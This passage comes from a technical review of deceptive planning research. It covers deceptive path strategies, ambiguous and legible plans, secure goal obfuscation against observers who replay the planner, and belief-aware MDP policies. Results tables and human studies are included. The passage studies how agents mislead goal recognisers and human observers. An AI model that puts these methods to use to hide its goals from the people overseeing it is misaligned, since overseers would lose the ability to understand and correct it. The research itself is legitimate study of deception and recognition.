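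In the **decoy first** strategy, the agent takes an optimal path to the decoy that gave the smallest radius, then turns towards the real goal. This is the simplest form of simulation, and many of the students in Jian and colleagues' drawing study did much the same. Every step up to the target node is deceptive. With the nearby decoy in the table, the route costs 8 + 4 = 12, 20 per cent more than the direct route. With the distant decoy, it would cost 22.

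**Direct to the target node.** The agent skips the decoy and takes an optimal path to the target node, which is the shortest way to pass through it. If the nearby decoy and the real goal are on open ground, where the agent can walk in a straight line, the whole route is about 11.4 long.

The weakness of going straight to the target node is that the real goal may become more probable than the decoy on the way. That doesn't happen in this example, where the cost difference halfway to the target node is −3.92 for the real goal and −4.13 for the decoy, so the decoy is more probable. If the two goals swapped roles, with the real one 8 units from the start and the decoy 10, the target node and the agent's path would stay the same, but every point between the start and the target node would be truthful. To remain deceptive, the agent would have to curve towards the decoy.

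**Biased towards the decoy.** A*, a standard search algorithm, next explores the node with the lowest total of the cost so far and the estimated cost remaining. In this strategy, the planner multiplies the estimate by a constant greater than 1 at any node that appears closer to the real goal than to the decoy. This gives those nodes higher totals, so the search tends to avoid them when alternatives exist.

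This is only an approximation, because the observer compares cost differences, not distances. With the nearby decoy, a node 5 units from the real goal and 4 from the decoy is not penalized, because the decoy is closer. The observer would still rank the real goal first there, because its cost difference is −5 and the decoy's is −4.

The **pruned** strategy checks each node against the observer model and removes the truthful ones from the search, so the planner finds the lowest-cost path to the target node on which every step is deceptive. Masters and Sardina used this to argue against the common idea that deceptive paths are full of loops and detours, since the pruned path is the rational choice for an agent that has decided to remain deceptive. However, it is the lowest-cost path only among deceptive paths through the chosen target node, and a lower-cost one might reach the radius somewhere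 else.

### What the strategies cost

Masters and Sardina tested the strategies on 50 problems, set on two maps from a standard collection of video game maps, and added three extra goals at random places in each problem. For each problem, they planned an optimal path and four deceptive ones, cut each path off at the radius, and calculated the observer's probabilities at six points along what was left.

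| Strategy | Mean path cost | Extra cost | Planning time | Deceptive at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal path | 215.9 | – | 0.2 | 78% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 74% | 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct to the target node | 245.2 | 14% | 2.0 | 92% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
| Biased towards the decoy | 245.6 | 14% | 1.9 | 90% | 72% | 68% | 70% |
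| Pruned | 248.7 | 15% | 1,423.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last four columns show the share of paths that were deceptive after the agent had covered that much of the distance to the radius. The paper gives no unit for planning time.

Only the decoy-first and pruned paths were deceptive at every check. That was bound to happen, because the planner and the test used the same kind of observer, and the pruned strategy removes every node at which this observer would identify the real goal. The more informative result is that the pruned paths were 15 per cent longer than the shortest route, while the decoy-first paths were 74 per cent longer. Pruning added only 3.5 units, or about 1.4 per cent, compared with going directly to the target node.

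Only 62 per cent of the paths that went direct were deceptive at the 90 per cent mark. The share then rose to 74 per cent, so some paths revealed the real goal and then hid it again. Biasing the search made little difference. The results were slightly better at some checks and slightly worse at others, perhaps because the distances it compares are a poor guide to the observer's ranking. Even without any effort to deceive, 40 per cent of the optimal paths were deceptive at the halfway mark.

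Pruning took nearly 7,000 times as long as finding the optimal path, because the program recalculated the probabilities at each node it considered. On a known map, a heat map would avoid most of this work if the starting point and the list of goals stay the same.

The average added distance also depends on where the extra goals happened to fall. Deception would add little distance in a city with two embassies on the same street, but it would add a lot, or be nearly useless, if the only embassy were isolated. The checks recorded only whether a step was deceptive, so a path that kept the real goal nearly tied with another scored as well as one that convinced the observer of the wrong destination.

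Masters and Sardina wanted to combine magnitude, density and extent into a single index, but did not do so in 2017. The three measures also rely on a map. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, later introduced measures that don't need a map, for use in other kinds of planning problems.

### When the observer remembers the route

Masters and Sardina defended their naive, rational observer for a single encounter, but they saw a problem even there. When an agent reaches a decoy and keeps going, a human observer immediately knows that the decoy was not the destination. The model doesn't account for this because it uses only the agent's current position. Under the model, a convoy that drives to the distant decoy in the earlier table and past it would remain deceptive for another 6 units. Masters and Sardina expected the direct path to fool a person for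 longer, but they tested their paths only against a program.

Xu and colleagues tested the four strategies against a recogniser that uses more of the agent's history. They used maps from the same collection, with two to five possible goals, and measured the recogniser's accuracy in five successive stretches of each path. Going to the decoy first worked best early on, but lost its effect faster than any other strategy once the agent had left the decoy. Pruning was the most deceptive strategy overall, so the main result of 2017 also held with this recogniser.

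The last deceptive point did less well. Xu and colleagues called it narrowly defined, because the planner calculates it from the real goal and a single decoy without using the other goals. On a small grid with one decoy, their recogniser also identified the real goal several steps before the calculated point on some of the paths, including the decoy-first and pruned ones. On those paths, an agent that relied on the formula would have continued its detour after it had stopped deceiving the observer.

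## 2018 to 2023: plans that fit several goals, and plans that fit only one

The observer in Masters and Sardina's work always sees exactly where the agent is, but in many tasks an observer sees much less. For example, someone who watches a port through informants may learn that a crane loaded a crate, but not which crate. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) moved goal hiding from routes to tasks like this, including stacking blocks and cooking, where an agent can exploit what the observer can't see.

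The port is the example in the revised version that Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) published under the same title. The port has to load a red crate onto a ship and take in new cargo. The informants know what the port held at the start, but afterwards they report only that something was loaded or that cargo arrived. Suppose the port held only the red crate. If it loads the ship first, the informants know what is on board. If it takes in the new cargo first, they can't tell which crate is on board. The two plans use the same actions and differ only in their order.

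### What the observer can work out

Kulkarni and colleagues call this a *controlled observability* problem. It consists of an ordinary planning task, a list of candidate goals and a model of the observer's sensors. The sensor model assigns one observation to each action and resulting state, but many of these pairs can share the same observation. The observer knows all of this except which goal is real, and receives the whole sequence of observations once the agent has finished.

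This observer keeps a *belief*, the set of all states the world could be in, rather than a posterior. After each observation, it takes every state in the belief, tries every action possible there, and keeps the resulting states that would have produced that observation. A candidate goal remains possible if at least one state in the final belief satisfies it.

A *k-ambiguous* plan reaches the real goal while leaving at least *k* candidate goals possible, and a *j-legible* plan reaches it while leaving at most *j* possible. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey that tried to organize the field's terms, treats the private plans of Keren and colleagues (2016) as a special case of *k*-ambiguous plans, with *k* = 2.

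### One search for hiding and showing

The same program searches for both kinds of plan. It works forward from the starting state and records the observer's belief alongside the actual state. An ordinary search ignores a second path to a state it has already visited. Here, the second path may leave the observer with a different belief, so ignoring it could miss the only solution. The program therefore repeats the search if necessary, each time using a larger sample of the belief to tell such cases apart. In the 2019 experiments, the first pass solved most of the problems.

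Only two parts of the program change. One is the goal test, which counts the goals in the final belief and requires at least *k* or at most *j*. The other is the heuristic, the estimate of remaining cost that guides the search:

- **To hide the goal:** cost to the real goal + cost from the belief to the *k* − 1 chosen decoys
- **To show the goal:** cost to the real goal + cost from the belief to the *j* − 1 tolerated goals − cost from the belief to all other goals

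The search favors low totals, so the minus sign moves it away from states where the observer could still suspect one of the other goals.

Kulkarni and colleagues state that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A belief can be any set of those states, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible beliefs.

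If a plan returns to the same state and belief, the agent can cut out the steps in between, so the shortest plan has a limited length. A program can guess the plan one action at a time, storing only the current state, the current belief and a step count, which takes exponential memory. By Savitch's theorem, a program can do the same without guessing and still use only exponential memory.

Kulkarni and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in EXPSPACE by comparing it with planning blind. A blind agent needs a single plan that reaches its goal from every state it might be starting in, and earlier work had shown that finding one is EXPSPACE-complete. In the comparison, the observer can't see the state, and the two candidate goals are "the goal holds" and "the goal doesn't hold". A 1-legible plan must then leave no state in the observer's belief where the goal fails, which is also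 what the blind agent needs.

This argument works for legible plans but not for ambiguous ones, since any plan that reaches the real goal leaves at least one goal possible. A planner can look for a *k*-ambiguous plan without storing beliefs. It can build *k* plans side by side, one per goal, and require them to give the same observation at every step, much like the two imaginary agents in Keren and colleagues' method. It then has to remember only *k* states, which puts the problem in PSPACE, the easier class to which ordinary planning belongs. This works because an ambiguous plan needs only a few alternative goals to remain possible, whereas a legible plan has to rule out every alternative.

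### Hiding a tower of blocks and a recipe

The 2018 version gives an example with a tower of four blocks, in which B is on C, C is on A and A is on D. The real goal is A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The sensor reports whether the robot arm lifts a block off another block, lifts one off the table, stacks one or puts one on the table, but not which block it moves.

The shortest plan takes six actions. The arm puts B on the table, then C, and then moves A from D onto B. An observer who knows the starting tower can follow the first five actions, because each time the arm can lift only one block off another. The observer can't tell whether the sixth action put A on B, on C or back on D. Neither decoy goal holds in any of these cases, so the observer can identify the real goal.

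The 3-ambiguous plan adds six more actions, after which the observer cannot rule out any of the three goals. The arm lifts C and puts it back, does the same with D, and then stacks C on D. To the observer, that last move could have been D going onto C or, if A had gone back onto D earlier, B going onto C.

The program found a 12-action plan when eight actions would have been enough. The ambiguity comes entirely from the last two actions, so the arm could have stacked C on D right after the first six. The search accepts any plan that passes the goal test, whatever its length.

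Kulkarni and colleagues repeat the example with a sensor that also identifies the block in the arm's grip. The plan they print ends with A on B and B on C, which achieves both the real goal and one of the decoys. But D never moves, so the observer can rule out D on C, and the plan fits two goals instead of the intended three.

They also demonstrated the method on a physical robot, Fetch, which adds an ingredient to a cup while a person watches. Its real goal is to add sugar, and the decoy is to add salt. The salt is in a labelled container and the sugar is in an unlabelled one. To hide its goal, the robot asks the person to stir, picks up the unlabelled container while they are busy, and pours. The person notices only that the robot picked up and poured some ingredient. When the robot is meant to make its goal clear, it instead asks the person to pass a labelled container of sugar.

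Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a robot could protect a proprietary recipe this way. However, they assume in their model that a person who has been asked to stir is inattentive, and they report no test of whether people do look away.

### Possible is not the same as likely

The guarantee is based on how many goals remain possible, regardless of how probable each one is. Suppose the observer of the 12-action plan expects the agent to be efficient, as the observers in earlier sections did, with equal priors and β = 1. The table shows how many actions the plan would waste under each goal and the resulting probabilities.

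| Goal | Actions in cheapest plan | Wasted actions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D on C (decoy) | 8 | 4 | 0.88 |
| A on B (real) | 6 | 6 | 0.12 |
| B on C (decoy) | 0 | 12 | less than 0.001 |

B was on C from the start, so an agent with that goal had no reason to act. The observer favours the wrong goal here only by luck. An agent that wanted D on C could produce the same 12 observations, and the observer would then give its real goal a probability of 0.88, even though the plan is 3-ambiguous.

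Chakraborti and colleagues make the same distinction between observers. Some of the work they survey assumes an observer who ranks goals by how rational the behaviour would be for each, while Kulkarni's work assumes one who accepts any goal that has a plan matching the observed behaviour. An agent that doesn't know which kind of observer it faces can't assume that a guarantee against one also holds against the other.

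### What hiding and showing cost

Both versions of the paper report experiments with block stacking, but they use different problems and settings. In the 2018 version, ambiguous plans had to fit all five candidate goals, and legible plans could fit at most three. In the 2019 version, ambiguous plans had to fit at least three goals, and legible plans at most two.

| Plan | Time, 2018 | Observations, 2018 | Time, 2019 | Actions, 2019 |
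|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 32 s | 9.3 | 197 s | 12.3 |
| Legible | 204 s | 6.9 | 214 s | 12.4 |
| Cheapest | – | – | 1 s | 9.6 |

Judging by the 2018 figures, hiding a goal seems to take less planning time than making it clear, but more actions. Even in 2018, though, ambiguous plans took longer to compute in a warehouse domain called Storage, averaging 38 seconds compared with 14 for legible plans. The averages also come from only 10 to 15 problems per domain, and planning times for ambiguous plans in the block-stacking domain had a standard deviation of 82 seconds, more than twice their mean.

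In 2019 tests with 50 problems per domain, the two kinds of plan were almost equally long, and both took nearly 30 per cent more actions than the optimal plan. Planning times were also close, mainly because the new program did extra work to protect ambiguous plans against an observer who has a copy of the program. Without that work, ambiguous plans took 123 seconds to find on average. The averages exclude 25 of the 150 problems because the planner ran out of time on them.

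In 2018, 3 of the 15 block-stacking problems had no legible plan, nor did 1 of the 10 problems in a domain where a robot carries objects between rooms. An agent can often make the observer less certain by adding a pointless action, and Kulkarni and colleagues even allow it to "pretend", setting off a sensor without changing anything. But it can't give the observer information that the sensors don't carry. Ambiguity has limits too, since a sensor that identified every action and state would leave only one possible state. If the 2019 program can't find a plan that fits *k* goals, it tries other decoys and, as a last resort, a smaller *k*.

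### An observer who has a copy of the planner

The 2018 planner contains no randomness, so it always produces the same plan for the same problem and real goal. An observer with a copy of the planner can run it on each candidate goal and compare the resulting observations with those the agent produced. If only one goal reproduces them, it must be the real one, even if the observations are consistent with several goals. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested adding random noise to the heuristic.

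Kulkarni had also proposed a stricter solution with Matthew Klenk, Shantanu Rane and Hamed Soroush in *Resource Bounded Secure Goal Obfuscation* (2018). According to Price and colleagues, this planner makes the same plan whichever goal is real and departs from it only at the last possible moment. An observer who reruns it with another goal therefore gets the same shared steps and can't use them to identify the real goal.

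Chakraborti and colleagues call a planner *secure* if it produces the same observations for every candidate goal, and trace the idea to a cryptographic requirement called independence of inputs. By that standard, the sensors must also miss the final departure. The 2018 planner looks for states that are equally far from the candidate goals, which Chakraborti and colleagues compare to the last deceptive point on a map. They note that this shortcut makes the planner incomplete, so it can fail to find a secure plan even when one exists.

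The published 2019 version of the unified framework uses chance instead:

1. The program randomly chooses a group of *k* goals that includes the real one.
2. It randomly picks one goal from the group and plans as if that goal were real.
3. It keeps the sequence of observations from this plan and discards the plan itself.
4. It finds another plan that produces the same observations but reaches the real goal.

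An observer who reruns the program may discover which goal it used in the second step, but that goal was drawn at random from the group, so the chance that it is the real one is 1 in *k*. The fourth step accounts for the extra planning time in block stacking. A quick version of this step raised the average planning time from 123 to 141 seconds but sometimes gave incorrect plans, and the reliable version raised the average to 197 seconds.

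The guarantee covers a single task. If an agent pursues the same goal several times and the program draws new decoys each time, an observer can rule out any goal that was not possible every time. With five candidate goals and *k* = 3, each of the four decoys has a one in two chance of being in the group. After three tasks, an average of 0.5 decoys would be left, assuming the observations fit no goals outside the group. The agent could avoid this by always using the same group.

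Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, accept that the 2019 method resists such replay attacks, but point out that an agent can hide its goal more easily from an observer with coarse sensors than from one that can see exact positions.

### Informing a friend and confusing an enemy

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) looks for a single plan that misleads an opponent about the agent's goal while revealing it to a teammate, as a footballer tries to do when feinting. This is possible only if the two observers have different sensors and the agent knows what each can detect.

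In its example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B have two packages each, so there are six possible pairs. The enemy sees only that the truck loads a package, while the friend can tell from the barcode which factory it came from. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs and the enemy with six. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which pair it has, and the enemy still has six possibilities. The truck can do this only because it is free to choose the packages. If a customer had ordered one from each factory, the truck could not narrow the friend's possibilities to fewer than four.

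Kulkarni and colleagues measure the quality of such a plan by its *goal difference*:

goal difference = (goals possible for the enemy − goals possible for the friend) / (number of candidate goals − 1)

The mixed delivery scores (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4, and the delivery from factory A scores (6 − 1) / 5 = 1, the maximum. Suppose all candidate goals are equally probable, and a plan leaves at least *k* goals that the enemy can't rule out and at most *j* that the friend can't. Then the enemy has at most a 1 in *k* chance of identifying the real goal, and the friend has at least a 1 in *j* chance.

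They developed two planners. The first turns the problem into an integer program, a set of equations and inequalities over whole-number variables, and finds the plan with the best goal difference for a given number of steps. It worked on three small problem types, such as movement on an 8-by-8 grid, but could not run on larger ones. The second extends the earlier search to track two beliefs. It is faster and handles larger problems, but it accepts any plan that meets the chosen limits, not necessarily the best one.

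With five candidate goals, the search achieved average goal differences of 0.26 for block stacking, 0.24 for logistics and 0.36 for a domain with drivers and trucks. Multiplied by 4, these differences come to only about 1 to 1.4 more possible goals for the enemy than for the friend. Planners that considered only one of the two observers did worse in all three domains.

### Hiding the plan when the goal is known

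An observer may already know the goal and want to know how the agent will reach it. Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and their survey arranges the terms in pairs:

| What the observer is unsure about | A plan that makes it clear | A plan that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Legible, or transparent | Goal-obfuscating, or private |
| The actions, when the goal is known | Predictable | Plan-obfuscating |

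They also define an *explicable* plan as one that matches what the observer expects the agent to do for a known goal. Such a plan can still be unpredictable if the observer would have expected several different plans. A *deceptive* plan goes further than an obfuscating one if it makes a decoy seem more likely than the real goal. Their survey reverses the usual terms, using "simulation" for hiding the truth and "dissimulation" for showing something false.

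The unified framework also covers the second row of the table. An *ℓ-diverse* plan produces observations that fit at least *ℓ* sufficiently different plans for the known goal. An *m-similar* plan produces observations that fit at least *m* similar plans. One way to measure the difference between two plans is to divide the number of actions they share by the number of distinct actions across the two plans, then subtract the result from 1.

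In the tower example, a 2-diverse plan has the arm stack C on B and take it off again before putting it on the table. An observer who knows that the goal is A on B can't tell whether C went onto B or back onto A. These two plans share six of nine distinct actions, so their difference is 0.33. In the experiments, diverse plans had to differ by at least 0.25 and similar plans by at most 0.5.

### Plans that mislead

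Kulkarni's planners leave the observer with several possible goals, including the real one. Price and colleagues argued in 2023 that this isn't deception, because an observer who still considers the real goal possible hasn't formed a false belief. They aimed to mislead an observer who sees every action, in any planning problem that a standard planner can handle.

They call an action truthful if it could be the next step of an optimal plan for reaching the real goal from the current state, and deceptive otherwise. This definition needs no model of the observer, but it classifies some behaviour differently from Masters and Sardina's. An agent on a shortest path can make a decoy look more probable than the real goal, yet all its actions count as truthful. Lifting a block and putting it straight back counts as deceptive, even if it doesn't suggest any other goal.

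Three measures follow from the definition:

- *Deceptive quantity* is the share of a plan's actions that are deceptive.
- *Deception cost* is the share of the plan's cost that exceeds the cheapest plan's.
- *Deception score* is deceptive quantity divided by deception cost, or zero if the plan costs no more than the cheapest one.

They tested a simple form of simulation, in which the agent first heads for the decoy closest to the real goal, against 12 other methods. Four of these use landmarks, which every plan for a goal must include. In their example, an agent must collect keys to reach a locked part of a grid. The shortest plan for the real goal requires four keys and takes 24 actions. Reaching one decoy requires three of the same keys and a green one.

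| Method | Actions | Deceptive actions | Deception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve the decoy with the most shared landmarks first | 48 | 14 | 0.58 |
| Collect the three shared keys first | 30 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Collect the shared keys, then the green one | 36 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Collect the keys that the most goals need first | 34 | 6 | 0.60 |

The other eight methods send the agent through an intermediate state. A *centroid* is a state with the lowest average cost to the candidate goals, and a *minimum covering state* is one with the lowest maximum cost. A state that is 1, 3 and 5 steps from three goals has the same average as one that is 3 steps from each, but its maximum is 5 instead of 3. Passing through either kind of state keeps several goals plausible. If the planner leaves the real goal out of the calculation, the chosen state draws attention towards the decoys.

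The deception score is less informative than it looks. If every action costs 1, plan length cancels out and the score is the number of deceptive actions divided by the number of extra actions. On a grid without diagonal moves, each step away from the goal adds two steps to the plan, so any detour made only of such steps scores 0.5, whether or not it leads toward a decoy. None of the methods averaged more than 0.5 in the grid tests.

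Price and colleagues also measured deception more directly, by testing the plans on two goal recognition programs. They used ten problems in each of three domains, with three candidate goals per problem. The table shows how much of each plan passed without the program that uses landmarks ranking the real goal first.

| Method | Actions, blocks | Real goal not first, blocks | Actions, logistics | Real goal not first, logistics | Score, logistics |
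|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 8.0 | 33% | 13.7 | 40% | 0 |
| Simulation | 17.7 | 79% | 21.3 | 91% | 0.72 |
| Decoy with most shared landmarks | 21.9 | 79% | 22.3 | 91% | 0.72 |
| Shared landmarks first | 13.0 | 40% | 17.5 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Centroid of the decoys | 12.6 | 57% | 22.9 | 78% | 0.74 |
| Minimum covering state of the real goal and the goal nearest the start | 12.0 | 41% | 16.0 | 54% | 0.85 |

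In logistics, the minimum covering state in the last row had the best score of all the methods but hid the real goal for only 54 per cent of the plan, compared with 91 per cent for simulation. It made the plan 17 per cent longer, while simulation made it 55 per cent longer. Achieving the shared landmarks first scored 0.70, yet it hid the goal from this recogniser no more often than the shortest plan did. The simpler recogniser, which doesn't use landmarks, did not rank the real goal first for 64 per cent of the plan, up from 44 per cent with the shortest plan.

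Simulation matched or nearly matched the best landmark method in every domain, so the main gain from landmarks was speed on complex problems. In logistics, planning a route through the most similar decoy took 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for simulation and about 150 seconds for the centroid of the decoys.

Price and colleagues report that longer plans were generally more deceptive, but extra actions helped only if they pointed to a decoy. In block stacking, the method that collects the shared landmarks and then the decoy's own landmarks had the largest share of deceptive actions (33 per cent) and the longest plans (25.6 actions). It hid the real goal from the landmark recogniser for 67 per cent of the plan. Simulation hid the goal for a larger share of the plan and used eight fewer actions.

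## 2018 to 2024: deceiving when actions have uncertain outcomes

The planners in the last two sections produce a fixed list of actions, which works only if the result of each action is certain. Suppose the convoy's route crosses a drawbridge that is up one time in five. If it is up, the driver has no further instructions, and the obvious detour may lead straight towards the embassy. The agent therefore needs a policy that gives an action for every place where it might end up.

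When outcomes are uncertain, the same policy may take the convoy along different roads on different days. Each path has its own last deceptive point, so the planner can only make the deception good on average. Liu and colleagues noted in 2021 that neither Masters and Sardina's methods nor Kulkarni's carry over to MDPs.

### A reward that depends on the observer's belief

Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, started from the reason an agent would want to deceive at all: an observer who guesses its goal can spoil it. An ordinary reward depends on the agent's state and action. A *belief-induced reward* also depends on what the observer believes at that moment:

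L(state, belief, action, time)

The belief can concern anything about the agent that matters to the observer, such as its goal, next move or position. Ornik and Topcu don't prescribe how L relates to the ordinary reward. In a simple case, L could be the ordinary reward plus a bonus or penalty that depends on the belief.

They plan with such a reward by combining the agent's state and the observer's belief into one larger state. Each action moves the agent and may change the belief. If the next belief depends only on the current state, belief and action, the combined states form an ordinary MDP, and standard methods can find the best policy. The planner spends time misleading the observer whenever that leads to more reward later, without needing a separate rule for deception.

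In the main example, robbers move around a grid with three banks, one of which is their target. The police see every move but don't know which bank is the target. After each move, the police keep their current belief with probability 0.9. Otherwise they pick at random among the banks the robbers just moved closer to, or keep their belief if there are none. At the target bank, the robbers gain 10 points per step while the police suspect a different bank and lose 10 per step when the police suspect the right one.

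Robbers who take the shortest route and stay at the bank eventually lose 10 points at nearly every step. The best deceptive policy earns an average of about 3.9 points. Under this policy, the robbers go to the bank and stay until the police realize it is the target, which takes about ten steps on average if the police were wrong when the robbers arrived. The robbers then head for another bank until the police change their minds, and then go back to the first.

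Ornik and Topcu also forbade the robbers to enter certain banks. Ruling out one decoy made almost no difference to their earnings, because the robbers used the other, but ruling out both cut their earnings considerably.

The planner in this example is given the police's belief at every step, which a real deceiver would rarely have. Without this information, the robbers earned less but still did much better than on the shortest route. Uncertainty about how quickly the police learn mattered less. The robbers still earned about 3.5 per step when the planner was given only a range of 0.05 to 0.2 for the probability that the police reconsider.

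The police are also easy to fool because they have no memory, so they fall for the same trick each time, as Ornik and Topcu acknowledge. The framework allows for chance in the agent's movements, but the robbers always move where they intend to, and only the police's beliefs change at random.

Cao and colleagues still build on this definition in 2026. It is hard to use in practice because there can be so many combined states. In a second example, an agent uses camouflage on a grid of 25 squares while an observer tries to keep track of its position, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of actual and believed position. If the belief is instead a posterior over goals, there are infinitely many combinations, because the probability of each goal can take any value between 0 and 1.

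### An observer who allows for inefficiency

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, avoided this difficulty by assuming an observer who, like Masters and Sardina's, considers only the agent's starting and current positions. The agent's current position then determines the observer's belief, so the planner doesn't need combined states.

The observer first works out how an agent with each candidate goal would behave. For a goal *G*, it expects the policy that minimises the expected total of

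cost of the step − α × entropy of the choice of action

among the policies that reach *G* with the highest possible probability. The entropy term follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what one knows. The *efficiency parameter* α sets how much randomness the observer allows for. As α approaches zero, the observer expects only the cheapest routes. As it grows, the observer expects the agent to wander.

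The calculation uses two quantities that depend on each other. Q_G(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* for an agent bound for *G*, and V_G(*s*) is the value of being in *s*:

Q_G(*s*, *a*) = −cost(*s*, *a*) + γ × (average V_G of the next state)

V_G(*s*) = α × log Σ exp(Q_G(*s*, *a*) / α), summed over the actions

Here γ is a discount factor just below 1, which keeps the totals finite. The second line is a softened maximum. It is close to the value of the best action when α is small, and gives more credit to the alternatives when α is large. A program repeats the two calculations until the values settle, once for each goal. The posterior is then:

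P(*G* | start, *s*) ∝ P(*G*) × exp((V_G(*s*) − V_G(start)) / α)

Savas and colleagues print this formula without the division by α, but their formula for the expected policy requires it. The two versions are the same when α is 1.

If outcomes are certain and α is small, V_G(*s*) is roughly the negative of the optimal cost from *s* to *G*. The exponent is then the negative of the cost difference divided by α, so the observer is the same as the one at the start of the report, with β equal to 1/α. With a larger α, the observer also takes into account routes that the earlier formula ignored. When four plans tie for the lowest cost and only one fits the observations, the maximum-entropy observer gives those observations a probability of about one quarter, while Ramírez and Geffner's method gives them one half.

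The posterior is an approximation when outcomes are uncertain, and Savas and colleagues say it holds when chance has only a limited effect on the agent's behaviour. The method can plan for any MDP, but its model of the observer is least reliable when chance affects that behaviour most.

### Putting a price on each step

The planner next charges the agent for every step at which the observer's beliefs are unhelpful. For exaggeration, the charge is

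1 + P(real goal) − P(most probable decoy)

which runs from 0, when the observer is certain of a decoy, to 2, when the observer is certain of the real goal. For ambiguity, the planner adds up the gaps between the probabilities of every pair of goals, counting each pair twice. The charge is 0 when all goals are equally probable.

At the junction in the first section, the observer gave the airport a probability of 0.71, the embassy 0.26 and the hospital 0.04. The charges there are:

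| Observer's belief | Real goal | Exaggeration | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the airport | Embassy | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Favours the airport | Airport | 1.45 | 2.68 |
| All three equal | Any | 1.00 | 0 |

Like entropy, the ambiguity penalty doesn't depend on which goal is real, so an agent using it will avoid even places where the observer is confident of the wrong destination.

Because the agent incurs a penalty at every step, a long feint can add more penalty than it avoids. The planner adjusts for this with a second discount factor, γₐ. It multiplies the penalty at each place by γₐ raised to the minimum number of steps needed to reach that place from the start. If γₐ is 1, distance makes no difference. If it is 0.8, the penalty at a place ten steps away is only 11 per cent of the full amount, so the agent can spend longer misleading the observer there.

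### Finding the best policy

Savas and colleagues find the policy with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent will take each action in each state. The program minimises the total charge, which is each of these numbers multiplied by the charge for that state, under two conditions:

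- The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, on average, except that it leaves the starting state one extra time.
- It must reach the real goal with the highest probability that any policy can achieve.

The second condition puts arrival before deception. The agent never takes a feint that would lower its chance of reaching the goal.

The solution can be converted into a policy. If, per trip, the convoy passes a junction 0.8 times and turns left there 0.6 times on average, it should turn left with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 whenever it reaches that junction. Standard software finds the best solution overall, whereas Dragan's gradient method can stop at one that is only better than similar solutions.

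The first linear program does not prevent the agent from wasting steps. On the line midway between two goals, for example, both goals stay equally probable and the ambiguity penalty is zero, so the agent could pace back and forth there without increasing its total penalty. A second linear program therefore picks, among the policies that achieve the minimum total penalty found by the first, the one with the fewest expected steps.

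### When the observer expects anything

Savas and colleagues varied α on a small grid with two goals, where each move cost 10. With α at 1 or below, the observer expected the agent to travel efficiently, so the agent could exaggerate with only a slight deviation. It avoided the area covered by shortest paths to the real goal, which led the observer to rule that goal out. With α at 5, the observer tolerated more inefficiency, so the agent had to move closer to the decoy. With α at 6 and γₐ at 0.8, it followed the same path as the decoy-first strategy. With α at 20 or above, it stopped deceiving and took a shortest path.

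The feint disappears because an observer who expects random movement learns nothing from the agent's actions. Each action is about as likely under one goal as under another, so the posterior stays at the prior. With equal priors, the exaggeration penalty is 1 everywhere, and if γₐ is 1, the agent can reduce the total only by taking fewer steps. The ambiguity penalty is 0 everywhere, so all policies tie in the first program and the second picks the shortest. No movement can mislead this observer, but the agent doesn't need to hide either, since even a direct route doesn't reveal its goal until it arrives.

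The planner must know α to choose the right feint, because a tolerant observer might not notice a slight deviation meant for a strict one. Savas and colleagues assume that the planner knows α and leave the effect of a wrong estimate to future work.

### Two tests with people

Savas and colleagues ran two online studies on grids with obstacles. Each participant saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of one path, guessed where the agent was going and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Twenty people judged each combination of path and stopping point. All the deceptive paths used exaggeration, because Dragan and colleagues had found it more deceptive than ambiguity.

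The first study had 320 participants and two goals that were far apart. It compared the linear-programming method with the decoy-first strategy, Dragan's gradient method and the shortest path. People guessed the wrong goal roughly ten times as often with the linear-programming method as with the shortest path, and twice as often as with the gradient method. The tenfold difference is partly due to how rarely people misread the shortest path, since at most one guess in ten about it can have been wrong. The decoy-first strategy also did significantly better than the gradient method and the shortest path. The linear-programming method and the decoy-first strategy still misled people halfway along the path, whereas most people recognised the gradient method's goal with high confidence soon after the first quarter.

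The degrees of freedom reported for this study fit three methods and 240 people rather than the study's four methods and 320 people, so the exact test values are doubtful, though the differences in wrong guesses are large.

The second study had 240 participants and four goals, and did not include the shortest path as a separate condition. Savas and colleagues had the decoy-first strategy visit the decoy nearest the real goal, but that decoy was on the way, so the "deceptive" path was the shortest one. The new method beat the decoy-first strategy on every measure. It did not differ significantly from the gradient method in its effect on people's first guesses or their confidence. It did significantly better than the gradient method only when Savas and colleagues also asked for a second guess and counted a person as fooled if both guesses were wrong. With the gradient method, many people guessed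 a decoy first but the real goal second.

Together, the studies support planning with a model of the observer more clearly than they support this particular planner. The decoy-first strategy worked only when the decoy was in a useful place, because it doesn't account for what the observer would conclude. Neither study included Masters and Sardina's pruned strategy, which does. Cutting each path at a percentage of its own length also favours long paths, since an agent on a large detour is still on it at the halfway mark. Moves were deterministic in both studies, so neither tested the method under the uncertainty it was designed for.

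### A deadline in Manhattan

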